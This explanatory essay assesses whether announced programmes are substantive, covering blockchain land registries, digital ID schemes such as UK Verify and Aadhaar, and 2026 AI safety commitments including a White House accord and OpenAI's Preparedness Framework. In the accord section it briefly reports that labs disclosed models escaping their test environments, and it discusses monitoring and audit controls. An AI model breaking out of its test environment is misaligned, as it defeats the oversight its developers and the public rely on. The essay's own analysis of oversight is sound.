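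Georgia's land registry began using blockchain in 2016 because Bitfury, a Bitcoin company that had set up in the country on generous terms, encouraged the government to try it. A 2019 study that U4 summarizes found no prior research comparing blockchain with other options and no evaluation of measures such as cost efficiency. Georgia's score on an international corruption index improved greatly after 2004 but levelled off after 2016. The levelling off is weak evidence against the blockchain, since a national index is too broad to detect a change in one agency's database. The earlier gains came before the blockchain, so it cannot have caused them, although enthusiasts often gave it credit.

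In Bitfury's design, the agency kept its records on a private blockchain and published hashes on Bitcoin's public one. Sikder (2025), in *Georgia Advances Land Registry and Real Estate Tokenization Following Dubai*, reports over 100,000 property transactions on the Bitcoin blockchain in 2017. But Graglia and Mellon noted that people still had to visit the agency's offices to complete a sale. The website of Exonum, Bitfury's blockchain platform, advertises that the existing registration process "was kept intact", with timestamps added. Keeping the process was probably sensible, since it worked well, but it means the old system still handled registration.

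The project's current status is uncertain. In December 2025 the justice ministry signed a memorandum with another blockchain platform, Hedera, to explore the "possible migration" of registry data (Rahimova, 2025, *Georgia signs MoU with Hedera to explore blockchain use in public registry*). A week later, the National Agency of Public Registry announced in *A new concept for transferring data to the blockchain network* (2025) that work had begun. In May 2026 a deputy minister was still presenting a "vision" for turning property into digital tokens, according to the agency's *The Deputy Minister of Justice presented an innovative vision* (2026). These plans are more ambitious than timestamps, so they do not prove that the earlier scheme lapsed, but they suggest that ten years of a "blockchain land registry" had left the registry itself largely unchanged.

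### How a dead pilot became a success

*Is Blockchain Hashing an Effective Method for Electronic Governance?* (2018) correctly reported that the Honduran project had ended. Two later papers were less accurate. *Blockchain for the Cybersecurity of Smart City Applications* (2022) cited Sweden and Ghana as countries that had started using blockchain in land registration, and *A Survey on Blockchain in E-Government Services* (2024) listed Honduras among the first countries to "implement" it.

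In *A systematic literature review on blockchain-based titles registries for transparent land administration*, Paavo and Rodríguez-Puentes (2025) wrote that Georgia, Honduras and Ghana "have had success combating corruption through blockchain" and counted Sweden as a success too. Elsewhere in the article, they described Ghana's results as "yet to be seen".

Their method helps to explain the mistake. They started with 185 papers, kept 23, and left out most technical reports and online presentations because these lack peer review. That rule suits medical trials, but news that a pilot project has failed tends to appear in the trade press or a consultant's report. Their account of Honduras credits an earlier World Bank programme with preparing the ground by digitizing titles. It draws on a 2016 paper whose authors included Regan and the local intermediary who had introduced him to the government.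 Graglia and Mellon, citing the same paper, reported that those digital records had become obsolete and that the registry had gone back to paper. Paavo and Rodríguez-Puentes cited Graglia and Mellon on other points but missed their long account of how the project failed.

Reports can become exaggerated without anyone lying, because companies publicize launches but seldom publicize endings, and each writer who cites a launch makes it sound a little more finished. Blockchange, a collection of case studies, similarly overstates the progress of Sweden's trial by dating small-scale official use to July 2017, almost a year before the live demonstration. Readers can guard against this by tracing a reported success back to someone who saw the system in use and checking the date.

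### Registries that moved in 2025 and 2026

The best current candidate for a working system is Saudi Arabia's. Bloomberg Government's *Saudi Arabia Advances Tokenized Real Estate Taxation Rules* (2025) reports that by December 2025 the country's Real Estate Registry had launched a national system for recording property on a blockchain and dividing it into tradable shares. The Armchair Trader describes the registry's ledger as the definitive record of property rights, a status Sweden's prototype never had. In February 2026, The Asset's *Saudi closes first tokenized property deed transaction* (2026) reported a transfer linked directly to the registry. Graana's *Saudi Arabia Executes World’s First Sovereign Tokenised Property Title Deed Transfer* identifies the parties as the National Housing Company and the Real Estate Development Fund. The deal shows that the technology works, but it is weak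 evidence of demand because both parties are state bodies.

REGA's *Real Estate Registry issues over 250,000 new title registration deeds since launch* reports a much larger Saudi number, counting deeds issued since May 2023. REGA, the country's property regulator, credits the programme's progress to good survey data from aircraft and drones. The programme began well before the blockchain launch, so the number is not evidence of 250,000 blockchain transactions, though it is evidence of a serious effort to establish who owns what.

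In Dubai, private customers are spending their own money, which hardly anyone did in the earlier pilots. Al Bayan's *شقة في دبي تباع خلال 118 ثانية بفضل تقنية ترميز صك الملكية* (2026) reported that 149 investors had bought a flat through a tokenized title deed in 118 seconds. *Dubai lowers entry to tokenised real estate with Dh1,000 minimum* (Usama, 2026) reported that a licensed platform halved its minimum investment to 1,000 dirhams in July 2026. The lower minimum may mean that the business is expanding or that it needs more buyers. But selling shares in flats is an investment business, and it can succeed while the ordinary register still determines who owns the building.

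New pilots also continue to appear. Hanoi approved one for its land records in October 2026, according to Kinh Tế Đô Thị's *Hà Nội thử nghiệm blockchain trong quản lý hồ sơ đất đai*.

### Five signals and where they mislead

These cases suggest five things to look for after an announcement.

| | Does the new record decide disputes? | Has the old process ended? | Did use grow after launch? | Were the data sound first? | Who pays later? |
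|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honduras | No | No | Never launched | No | Nobody |
| Ghana | No sign of it | No sign of it | No published results | No, most land lacked titles | Unclear |
| Sweden | No | No | Demonstration only | Yes | No system to fund |
| Georgia | Apparently not | No | Over 100,000 transactions in 2017 | Yes | Unclear, though the agency has its own income |
| Saudi Arabia | Officially yes | Unclear | First transfers only | Yes, where surveyed | Unclear |

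**Legal effect** is the most informative of these, because it determines which record counts when the blockchain and the official database disagree. In Sweden, it would have been the official database. Estonia ran a blockchain notary project in 2016 but gave its documents no legal force. For an AI company's safety tests, the equivalent question is whether a bad result can stop a release or only goes into a report.

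This test can underrate Georgia's registry, because a timestamp may help expose tampering even if it binds no court. It can also overrate Saudi Arabia's, where the new record has official status but a short history. A court ruling that favored the blockchain entry over a conflicting paper deed would be much stronger evidence than a declaration.

**Retiring the old process** shows that an organization trusts the new one enough to depend on it. Almost every company that Graglia and Mellon studied had set up its register alongside the official one. In 2017 a buyer paid $60,000 in cryptocurrency for a property in Kyiv. Promoters called the sale a first for blockchain, but it still went into the legal registry on paper.

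However, a careful registrar would run both systems for a while. GIM International's *Blockchain for Land Administration* pointed out that a blockchain has no single registrar who can correct an error, and someone could lose their home because of a mistake. Running both systems in the first year is therefore weak evidence that the blockchain registry is ceremonial, but the evidence is much stronger if both are still running after five years with no planned end. The old system can also return after it is retired. Honduras spent roughly $100 million on digital property systems before its registry returned to paper.

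**Use after launch** is easy to count, but the count is easy to misinterpret. Georgia does well on this test, but if the agency's software timestamps every transaction automatically, the total rises whether or not anyone finds the timestamps useful. A similar problem arises in Zambia, where Medici Land Governance, a subsidiary of the American retailer Overstock, issued 50,000 titles in a blockchain project. A family may value its first title without caring how the government stores it. A better measure would be the number of banks, buyers or judges who checked the blockchain record before making a decision.

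Clean data separates Georgia from Honduras and Ghana. In 2016, GIM International judged Georgia a good fit because its registry already covered nearly the whole country. But Sweden had excellent records and adopted nothing, because its registry worked well and there was little reason to change it. Good data makes success possible but doesn't show that anyone intends to achieve it. Waiting for perfect data can also be a mistake. Graglia and Mellon warned that a full clean-up might stir up disputes and delay a project for years, and they thought that moving imperfect records to a more transparent system could help expose the errors.

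How a project is funded is a reasonable early sign of whether it will last. In Honduras, the companies bore the risk, so no government agency had much to lose if the pilot failed. Georgia's agency has its own income, so it could keep a system running after a vendor left, but that does not show that it would. In Zambia, Medici expected a share of the extra tax revenue that land titles would bring in. A vendor on those terms has a good reason to stay, but also a reason to favour land that the government can tax.

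## Digital ID rollouts: enrolment, use and results

Digital identity programmes are a better test than blockchain land registries, most of which never got far enough for anyone to judge whether they worked. Governments have built several digital identity systems and put them into daily use, though some still missed their purpose. The UK's Verify system met its technical specification but attracted only a fraction of the expected users. India has given almost every adult an Aadhaar identity number, but when one state required it at ration shops, some eligible families lost food.

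A digital identity lets people prove who they are, or a single fact such as their age, without showing paper documents. Governments hope it will reduce fraud and save staff time. Officials usually report a programme's outputs, the things it directly produces, such as accounts opened or cards printed. Its outcomes are the changes it is supposed to bring about, such as less fraud or pensions that arrive on time. Outputs come sooner, are easier to count and are largely under a manager's control. But a government can deliver every output it promised and still not achieve the intended outcome, a failure known as means–ends decoupling.

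### Verify's targets and results

The Government Digital Service, a team in the UK's Cabinet Office, began public trials of GOV.UK Verify in October 2014. Verify was supposed to become the default way for people to prove their identity to the government online. Someone claiming a benefit or a tax refund chose a company such as Barclays, Experian or the Post Office, which checked their documents and records and gave them a login. The department handling the claim then had to find that person in its own files.

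The National Audit Office audits public spending for Parliament. Its *Investigation into Verify* (2019) compared Verify's results with the targets in the programme's business cases.

| | Target or forecast | Position in February 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| People signed up | 25 million by 2020 | 3.6 million |
| Government services connected | 46 by March 2018 | 19 (17 in March 2018) |
| Sign-up attempts that succeeded | 90% | 48% |
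| Benefits, 2016–17 to 2019–20 | £873 million | £217 million (revised estimate) |

Two years earlier, the government's reviewers of major projects had called the platform "an innovative technical success" that was "performing to specification", but said it was not producing the promised benefits. If an outsider had asked then for proof of implementation, the Government Digital Service could have shown working software, contracts with identity companies, a set of standards and more than a million users.

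Even the 48 percent success rate overstated how often Verify worked. It left out people who gave up before choosing a company, for example because they did not have the right documents to hand. It also counted an attempt as a success once the company had confirmed someone's identity, whether or not they then reached the service they wanted. At the Driver and Vehicle Licensing Agency in 2018, 38 percent of people who tried to use Verify opened an account, but 8.3 percent of those gave details that did not match the agency's records, so only about 35 in every 100 people who tried both opened an account and had their details matched.

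Verify's biggest customer was Universal Credit, the UK's main working-age benefit. The Department for Work and Pensions had planned to use it to check 90 percent of claimants' identities, but the National Audit Office put the figure at 38 percent. The department expected to spend about £40 million over ten years on manual checks instead. The Rural Payments Agency, which pays farm subsidies, gave up on Verify when its customers struggled with it and went back to its own registration process, which 85 percent of them were still using in 2019.

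Ministers did not make Verify compulsory early on, so departments could keep their own systems. The tax authority, HMRC, kept its own partly because Verify could not handle businesses or agents acting for other people. Departments also showed little interest in paying for Verify. HMRC paid £6.7 million, but six other bodies left invoices totalling £2 million unpaid. Two of them said they had no record of receiving any invoices, which suggests they did not depend on the service.

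The number of services expected to join also fell, from 100 in the 2014 business case to 50 in the 2015 one and 46 in the 2016 one. Each business case concluded that the programme was worth continuing. In 2017 the Government Digital Service added a lower level of assurance, partly to increase user numbers. This level establishes that the same user has returned to a service, but not who the user is. Some services need only that, but the programme was meant to establish who people are, so including these users would have raised the total by counting something different. The change did not raise user numbers much.

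Verify lost its public funding because it failed a test set in advance. In May 2018 the Treasury and the Cabinet Office gave the programme until June to show that the lower level of assurance was viable and that the main departments would commit to Verify. Only the Department for Work and Pensions committed. In October the government announced that it would stop funding Verify in March 2020. The test was effective because the people who set it controlled the money, but it came seven years into the programme, after more than 20 reviews and at least £154 million of spending.

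The Government Digital Service said such challenges are to be expected when a government works with new technology, according to *Government responds to highly critical GOV.UK Verify audit* (Flood, 2019). It also had a reasonable explanation for many of the missing services. Of the 46 it had expected to join, it said, 18 had not yet gone digital, 14 no longer needed online identity checks and six had closed. The auditors credited the programme with helping to define identity standards and develop a private market, but still found it difficult to justify the successive decisions to continue.

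The benefits figure needs as much care as the user count. About two-thirds of the revised £217 million was money that departments had supposedly saved by not building their own identity systems. The auditors could not reproduce the estimate from the evidence they were given. Savings of this kind depend on a guess about what departments would otherwise have built, so they are not a measured outcome.

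### The national ID that Britain cancelled

The UK's next attempt did not get as far. In September 2025 the prime minister, Keir Starmer, announced a national digital ID that would be mandatory for right-to-work checks, presenting it as a way to curb illegal migration. In January 2026, according to Computer Weekly, the government dropped the requirement and put less emphasis on migration. New Vision's *UK's next PM scraps digital ID scheme* (2026) reported in July that the incoming prime minister, Andy Burnham, would abandon the scheme.

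Announcing the end of a programme can also win approval without moving much money. Burnham's spokesperson said the scheme's time and resources would go to "where it's most needed", such as help with the cost of living. But Dunlop and Rutter point out in *Andy Burnham’s ID card surprise is very unsurprising* that the scheme had never had a budget in the government's spending review, so there were no savings to redirect. About 60 people had been working on it, mainly on a public consultation and a bill for Parliament, and the technical work had not started.

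As of December 2026, the government-issued ID is cancelled, but much of the surrounding work continues. Biometric Update reported that the government was going ahead with One Login, a single account for government services, and with plans for private-sector digital ID. Dunlop and Rutter expected right-to-work checks to become digital anyway, and the government's phone wallet for official documents to continue. Someone tracking the promise could record it as broken and miss this work. Counting One Login accounts would repeat the mistake made with Verify. The National Audit Office's *Managing digital identity* (2026) warned that a shared login does not connect the records behind it. Departments must still match each person to the right file, and much of their data is fragmented or poor.

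### Aadhaar at the ration shop

India's Aadhaar is a 12-digit number linked to a person's fingerprints and iris scans. The government has issued more than 1.3 billion of them since 2010, so by enrolment it is one of the most successful public programmes in the world. One of its main purposes was to stop theft from welfare schemes. An experiment in the eastern state of Jharkhand tested whether it did, which enrolment figures cannot measure.

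Poor households in Jharkhand buy heavily subsidized grain from local ration shops. Some of the grain never reaches them, because dealers divert it and sell it at the market price. Economists call this leakage and measure it by comparing the grain the government sends out with the grain households say they received. To reduce leakage, the state put a fingerprint reader in each shop. A customer's fingerprint had to match an Aadhaar record before the dealer could enter a sale, which made it harder to invent sales to people who had never come.

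*Identity Verification Standards in Welfare Programs* (Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar, 2025) reports a test of this, run with the state on a population of about 15 million beneficiaries. Randomly chosen subdistricts got the readers first, and the others served as a comparison group until their turn came. The fingerprint checks did not reduce leakage by themselves. One likely reason is that a fingerprint shows that the customer came to the shop, but not that the dealer handed over the full ration. The checks also made collecting rations slightly more costly for the average household, and households that had not linked an Aadhaar number to their ration card lost about 10 percent of their benefits.

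Leakage fell sharply only after the state began using the fingerprint readers' records to decide how much grain to send. If the records showed that a dealer should still have 200 kilograms in stock, the state sent 200 kilograms less. But a dealer who had already sold that grain illegally could pass the shortage on to customers. Households' rations therefore fell along with leakage. This second stage was not randomized, so the evidence on its effects is weaker than that on the fingerprint checks.

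Muralidharan and colleagues estimated that 1.5 to 2 million legitimate beneficiaries lost access to benefits at some point during the reforms. That would be 10 to 13 percent of the 15 million people in the experiment, or a smaller share if the estimate covers a wider area.

Almost no routine statistic would have shown that families were going without food. Enrolments, installed readers and matched fingerprints could all rise while this happened. The money saved is also misleading, because the government spends less both when it stops a theft and when it turns away an eligible family. The researchers could tell these savings apart only because they surveyed households.

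### What the programmes' defenders can point to

The best evidence in favour of biometric identity comes from the same three economists. *Building State Capacity* (Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar, 2016) studied Smartcards, which used fingerprints to authenticate wage and pension payments in the southern state of Andhra Pradesh. The state randomized the rollout across 157 subdistricts with 19 million people. Workers on a public employment scheme got their money faster and more predictably, less of it went missing, and the researchers found no sign that people lost access. The time workers saved was worth as much as the system cost.

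Andhra Pradesh had not finished introducing the cards and kept paying people who did not have one. Jharkhand was stricter, and its later reforms were designed to cut state spending on grain. Andhra Pradesh's less complete programme served its users better, probably in part because people could still be paid when the technology failed them. The comparison cannot prove this, since one programme handled money and the other grain, and the two states differ in many ways. Still, it is evidence against treating a higher rate of implementation as better in itself.

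Defenders of the Jharkhand reforms can point out that corruption fell, and that a government can spend what it recovers on other poor people. Some of the exclusions were presumably temporary, since a household could regain its rations by linking a number to its card. A policymaker might accept a brief loss for a few households in return for a lasting reduction in theft. But the excluded families had done nothing wrong, and restoring their rations later did not feed them in the meantime. Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar later reviewed more than a decade of research on biometric welfare payments in India, and the first of their five recommendations was to build in safeguards.

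### Kenya's missing assessment

In spring 2019 Kenya's government registered more than 35 million people in about two months for Huduma Namba, a single identity number meant to bring together separate agencies' records. It did so without first putting adequate regulations in place. Rights groups sued, and in January 2020 the High Court allowed the programme to continue only if the government first adopted such regulations. The court also barred the collection of DNA and precise home locations. The government began issuing cards that November.

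In October 2021, Justice Jairus Ngaah of Kenya's High Court ruled the card rollout unlawful in *Republic v Joe Mucheru* and quashed it because the government had not done an impact assessment. Kenya's Data Protection Act requires one before anyone processes personal data in ways that pose a high risk to people's rights. The assessment identifies what could go wrong, such as a leak or the exclusion of people without papers, and sets out how to prevent it. Justice Ngaah ordered the government to do one before the rollout could proceed.

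The government argued that the Act had come into force only in November 2019, after the mass registration. Justice Ngaah held that the Act applied anyway, because the constitution already protected privacy. The government's argument has some merit for the registration drive, which broke no data protection statute at the time, but it is much weaker for the cards, which the government began issuing a year after the Act took effect.

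William Ruto's government, elected in 2022, replaced Huduma Namba with Maisha Namba. The High Court suspended that scheme too in December 2023, after the Katiba Institute, a constitutional rights group that had helped bring the 2021 case, argued that it also lacked a proper impact assessment. The court lifted the suspension in February 2024. A temporary suspension does not establish that the objection was right, but a second programme facing the same complaint as the first is not encouraging.

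### What to count

A digital identity becomes useful to a person only after several stages, and officials can choose which stage to report. They have a reason to choose an early one, because each count usually looks worse than the one before. Enrolment counts the people whose data the government has collected, and issuance counts the cards it has printed. Usage shows that people have tried the system, perhaps because they had no alternative, as eight of Verify's 19 services offered no other way in online. The first measure of whether an identity is useful is how many people obtain services with it. The number of people wrongly refused is the hardest to obtain, since the record of a rejected fingerprint doesn't show whether it came from an impostor or a labourer with worn fingertips.

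The best sign of a serious programme is therefore an outcome measure that its managers chose before they knew the results. Verify's business cases deserve some credit for setting specific targets, without which the auditors would have had little to judge it by. But a target can measure output rather than outcome, as "25 million users" did, and managers can revise it, so an outsider should keep the earliest version and compare later ones with it. For an AI lab, the equivalent outcome measure would be a stated reduction in some danger rather than a count of safety tests.

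Published failure rates are also good evidence of a substantive commitment, because an organization interested only in approval would rather not publish them. The Government Digital Service displayed Verify's poor success rate on a public website, which a purely ceremonial programme would be unlikely to do. Readers still need to check whom a rate counts. Verify's left out people who gave up before choosing a company, and a fingerprint reader's error rate leaves out families who have stopped going to the ration shop. Independent surveys are the best way to find such people, but they are expensive and their results usually arrive late.

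A working complaints route can find them sooner. Its value depends on whether a person whom the system refuses can reach somebody with the power to overrule it, and on how long that takes, since a correct decision three months later is little help to a family that depends on rations. A phone number on a website is not enough. A low number of complaints may mean that people are satisfied or that they don't know where to complain, so the number of complaints that ended with the person getting what they were owed is more informative.

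Safeguards are the easiest of these to check early, because an outsider needs to know only when the government completed a safeguard, such as an impact assessment, and when it launched the programme. An assessment completed after launch could not have influenced the decision to launch, and by then the government had money and reputation at stake in continuing. Completing it before launch does not prove much by itself, because a consultant can write an assessment that changes nothing. It helps to look for something the government changed or postponed because of its findings.

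## Turning an announcement into claims that can be checked

The National Audit Office could show how far Verify had fallen short because the programme's business cases contained numbers and dates. Many AI commitments contain neither, so before asking whether a company has kept its word, an outsider has to work out which parts of the announcement could be shown to be broken. For a short text, this takes an hour or two of close reading. It produces a list of testable promises but doesn't predict whether the company will keep them.

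### Seven things to record

Start from the announcement itself rather than the press coverage, and save a dated copy. Then split the text into single promises, each with one act that somebody could carry out or neglect independently of the others. "We will test our models and publish the results" is two promises, since a company could run the tests and keep the results private. For each promise, record:

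1. the actor, meaning the organization and, if possible, the person or body within it that has to act
2. the act
3. the deadline, or the event that triggers the duty
4. the evidence that the actor must publish
5. the exceptions
6. who may waive the promise
7. what happens if the actor fails.

These entries come only from the announcement's text and stay blank where the text doesn't give an answer. They keep the exact verb because it determines how much the company has promised. A company that "aims to" do something has kept its word if it tried, and saying it "may" do something doesn't commit it to anything.

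The next step is to ask whether an outsider would notice, the day after the deadline, if the actor had done nothing. If not, the promise can't visibly fail, however serious it sounds.

### The White House accord, promise by promise

On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, Trump's preferred term for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four commitments. Companies should have internal controls that monitor what their models can do and whether they behave as intended. An internal team should check that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems. An independent external auditor or evaluator should also assess the controls. An independent committee of the board should receive reports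 from all of these people and make sure that the company acts on them.

The controls should also prevent models from hacking into or entering technical systems in unintended ways. Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had recently disclosed that models had got out of their test environments.

The accord set no dates, so for the next nine weeks no company could miss a deadline. Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the accord had no enforcement mechanism, and Basu (2026) called it "deliberately light-touch" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

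That changed on 3 December, when the companies agreed deadlines with the Super Intelligence Force, a federal task force. According to Ruberry's *Trump unveils AI task force* (2026), the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission head it. Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026) lists five dated commitments from the White House's statement, which are the first five rows below. The other three rows are promises from September that still have no date.

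| Promise | Deadline | Can it fail visibly? | What could go wrong out of sight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form an internal team to monitor model safety | 31 December 2026 | Only if the company has to name the team | An existing team gets a new title |
| Hire an external auditor | 31 December 2026 | Only if the company has to name the auditor | The audit is narrow, or never finishes |
| Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls | 31 December 2026 | Yes | The roadmap lists controls the company already has |
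| Have minimum internal standards for those controls | 31 January 2027 | Only if the company publishes them | The standards are too low, or staff ignore them |
| Aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance | 31 January 2027 | No, because the promise is only to aim | The committee never meets, or meets and asks nothing |
| Fix the problems that the team and auditors find | None | No | A known problem stays open |
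| Keep models from entering systems in unintended ways | None | Yes, if the victim or the company reports it | Nobody detects or discloses the intrusion |
| Meet other companies regularly to set standards | None | No, because "regularly" has no number | The meetings produce nothing |

The promise to announce a roadmap is the only dated one that is certain to fail publicly if a company does nothing, because the company can only keep it in public. A company that says nothing about its auditor on 1 January may still have hired one.

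The auditor promise has other gaps. Its deadline applies only to the hiring, and as Stan points out, nothing fixes when the auditors must finish. A company could sign a contract on 30 December and receive its first report in 2028 without breaking its promise. The report would go to the board committee, and neither Mascellino nor Stan describes any duty to publish it. Their accounts also mention no exceptions and nobody with the power to waive the promise. These omissions don't show that the promise is strict, because a company doesn't need an exception to a promise it can miss without any known consequence.

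Even the promised act is loosely defined. Avani Desai, who runs Schellman, a firm that assesses companies' technology controls, pointed out in *Schellman CEO* (2026) that the accord does not define who may carry out an assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore fulfil the same commitment with audits of very different quality. One might hire the firm that helped design its controls, or leave its biggest risks out of the audit's scope. The objection is sound, even though Schellman sells AI assurance and would probably gain from stricter rules about who may provide it. The experiment in Gujarat showed what can happen when inspected companies choose and pay their own auditors.

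A version the public could check might read: "By 31 January 2027, each company will publish its auditor's name, the scope of the audit and any other business between the two firms. By 30 June 2027, it will publish the findings, leaving out only details that would help an attacker."

Reports disagree about how firm the December deadlines are. LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, calls them binding. Stan describes the pledges as voluntary, and Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes a Semafor report that calls the accord itself "nonbinding". The seventh item on the list is more useful here than these labels, and LaCasse reports that it is unknown what repercussions, if any, a company would face for missing a deadline. When the task force told the labs in October to report incidents, it warned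 that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", according to Stan's *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (2026). That warning may worry a company's lawyers, but it doesn't specify a penalty that anyone can check.

The September reports list xAI among the signatories, but Stan's December list has SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, in its place. Any record of the accord should name the legal entity bound by each commitment, because a commitment can lapse in a reorganization without the company renouncing it. For Nvidia, which mainly sells chips, it is also not obvious which models and controls an auditor would examine.

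The deadlines are still an improvement, since by February outsiders will be able to say something about each company that they could not have said in October. But the dates apply to things that companies have to set up, much like the codes of the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme. The promises closest to the accord's purpose, fixing known problems and keeping models out of other people's systems, have no dates. The second promise does not need one, because a single intrusion breaks it, but outsiders often learn of an intrusion from the company responsible. A company that discloses an intrusion will look worse than one that hides it, so a fair record should give credit for disclosure.

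The companies also gave themselves only four weeks to form a team, hire an auditor and announce a roadmap. This may reflect urgency, or it may mean they had already done most of the work. In that case, meeting the deadline will be weak evidence that they will keep harder promises.

### The Dumfries House Principles

A second set of promises appeared the same week, and it gives outsiders much less to check. King Charles III had invited AI developers and others to a meeting at Dumfries House in Scotland, and two months of negotiation followed. The Ditchley Foundation, a nonprofit that runs conferences on relations between Britain and the United States, drafted the resulting ten principles. LaCasse names Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia and Microsoft among the signatories. Microsoft had not signed the White House accord.

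The developers promise to build models that are "safe, honest and transparent by design" and to make sure people stay in control of them. Other principles concern the environment, prudence, fairness and human dignity. It is clear who must act, but the promised act is to give a product certain qualities, and the principles don't specify how much of each quality is enough. LaCasse mentions no deadlines, published evidence, exceptions, waivers or penalties, and reports that it is unclear whether the principles bind anybody.

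If a signatory promises that its model is honest "by design" and the model then lies to a customer, the company could reply that it had designed the model to be honest and that the lie was a defect. The words "by design" make the promise a claim about what the developers intended, which is far harder to disprove than a claim about what the model does. A promise to protect the environment could be tested against a figure for electricity or water use, but only if the company had committed to one.

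The signatories may still have been sincere. The King spoke of "robust debate" and occasional disagreement, and people seldom argue for two months over words they think are meaningless, although some may have been arguing to keep the words harmless. The principles, though aspirational, may also lead to action. But they can't be used to show that a company has broken its word, whereas the accord can, at least for its roadmap.

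### What OpenAI's framework leaves to its chief executive

A frontier safety framework contains many more promises than either of these texts, and it usually includes instructions for several people inside the company. *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation practices* (Coggins, Saeri and colleagues, 2025) analyses in detail Version 2 of OpenAI's framework, published in April 2025. The framework sets out how OpenAI tracks model capabilities that could lead to "severe harm", meaning death or grave injury for thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

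The method comes from the study of affordances, the actions that an object makes easier or harder for a particular person. For example, a speed bump discourages fast driving, while a locked gate refuses entry. Coggins and colleagues applied this idea to text by asking whether each relevant passage requests, demands, encourages, discourages, refuses or allows an act. Only passages that demand or refuse an act leave the actor no choice. They repeated the analysis for three actors: the chief executive (or someone the chief executive designates), an internal Safety Advisory Group made up of OpenAI leaders, and the board's Safety and Security Committee.

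They also compared the framework's coverage with the MIT AI Risk Repository, which sorts more than 1,600 risks from published research into 24 categories. The framework prioritizes evaluating three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. By their count, it requests some evaluation in three of the 24 categories and some research in three more, and leaves the other 18 optional.

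Their findings about authority are more important. The chief executive appoints the Safety Advisory Group and is responsible for resourcing the work. When a model reaches a "High" or "Critical" level of capability, the group recommends safeguards, which it should try to keep as "targeted and non-disruptive as possible". The chief executive can approve or reject these recommendations, or decide without the group, because under the framework the group cannot "filibuster". The board's committee oversees these decisions and can require information, and the board may reverse them. In the seven-part record, the framework has a trigger instead of a deadline, and the chief executive is the person who may waive the safeguards.

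Coggins and colleagues concluded that the framework demands no evaluation of any risk. One of their reasons, that the framework is "materially nothing more than a PDF file", weakens this conclusion. No company policy could demand anything by that standard, so the result cannot separate a weak framework from a strong one. They also applied the standard unevenly, classing the board's power to reverse a decision as only a request but the denial of a veto to the Safety Advisory Group as a refusal, even though both provisions are in the same PDF.

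They also find that the framework encourages the release of models with "Medium" capabilities for severe harm. OpenAI had dropped the labels "low" and "medium" because they had played no operational part in its preparedness work. It had earlier released its o1 model after rating it "Medium" for biological and chemical risks and for persuasion. "Allows" would be a fairer verb than "encourages", because the framework simply stops mentioning the category. They do not report testing whether other readers would choose the same verbs, which matters because their method depends so heavily on that choice.

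The findings about the chief executive hold despite these objections, since anyone can check them against the sentences the paper quotes. The related claim that he co-led the board committee meant to oversee him has weaker support, because it relies on a 2024 announcement of the committee's first members, which does not show who sat on it a year later.

The text can also understate what OpenAI does. The company tested its o3 and o4-mini models for hallucination, deception and several other problems outside the framework's priorities, and it describes the framework as one part of a larger "safety stack". A blank in the record means the company has not promised to do something, though it may do it anyway.

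One exception in the framework deserves more credit than it got. If another developer releases a dangerous system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own, but only if it judges that doing so does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, acknowledges the change publicly, and stays more protective than the other developer. Coggins and colleagues treated this mostly as a loophole, and OpenAI would indeed judge for itself whether it had met the conditions. But outsiders could notice if it failed to announce the change, whereas they couldn't detect a breach of most of the White House accord. If critics punish a company for writing down its exceptions and naming who may waive its rules, other companies will learn to leave both out.

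These findings apply only to Version 2. OpenAI replaced the original framework of December 2023 after 16 months, and by December 2026 Version 2 was 20 months old, so anyone judging OpenAI's present policy should first look for a later version. It is best to code each new version from the beginning and compare it row by row with the previous one, because someone reading only the new text can easily miss a promise that has been dropped.

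### When vague wording is justified

There is a reasonable case for leaving a commitment vague. Wijen's warning about rigid rules applies most strongly while nobody knows which tests will reliably reveal a dangerous model. According to Duball, House Speaker Mike Johnson told reporters in September that an earlier congressional task force's AI principles had become obsolete, partly because the technology had moved on. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Anthropic's Dario Amodei described the White House accord as a start.

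Precision can also narrow a commitment to whatever is easiest to measure. Measurability was one of OpenAI's five criteria for choosing which risks to prioritize, and Coggins and colleagues rightly object that a risk can be severe without being measurable.

This argument applies to the technical content of a promise, such as which tests to run and what score should stop a release. It does not apply to the auditor's name, the date of the report or the person who can grant an exception, because none of these depends on unsettled science. Desai notes that the assurance profession has spent decades developing standards of independence for financial reporting, cybersecurity and privacy. The companies could have used those standards in September.

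Vague wording is also safer when someone outside the company will decide what it means. Courts, for example, have long applied "reasonable care" to machines that nobody had imagined when judges first used the phrase. The accord has no equivalent of a court, and according to Mascellino, Trump told reporters that AI firms should police themselves. If each company interprets "independent" and "minimum" for itself, the flexibility benefits the company whether or not the science improves.

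A vague promise should therefore come with a deadline for making it specific. The accord now has something close to this, with roadmaps due on 31 December and minimum standards due a month later. If those documents name tests, thresholds and dates, September's wording will look like a reasonable first draft. If they mostly repeat that wording, unsettled science will be a poor excuse, because the companies will have had four months to write down at least what they already do.

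## Checking the record of past promises

The companies in the White House accord have until 31 December to announce their roadmaps. Their record on earlier promises gives some indication of whether they will do so and how they will treat the harder promises in the accord. Five of the six original signatories had already made voluntary safety commitments to the White House in 2023, and outsiders have since checked how well the companies kept them.

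The usual starting point is a base rate, meaning how often organizations have kept commitments of the same kind. It is best to define "the same kind" before looking at any results, since it is easy to pick comparisons that give the expected answer. A promise to publish a document, for example, is much easier to keep than a promise to give a safety team computing power or to pause training. The next step is to list every promise in the chosen group, including forgotten ones, and record whether, by a stated date, the organization had kept it, broken it or left outsiders unable to tell.

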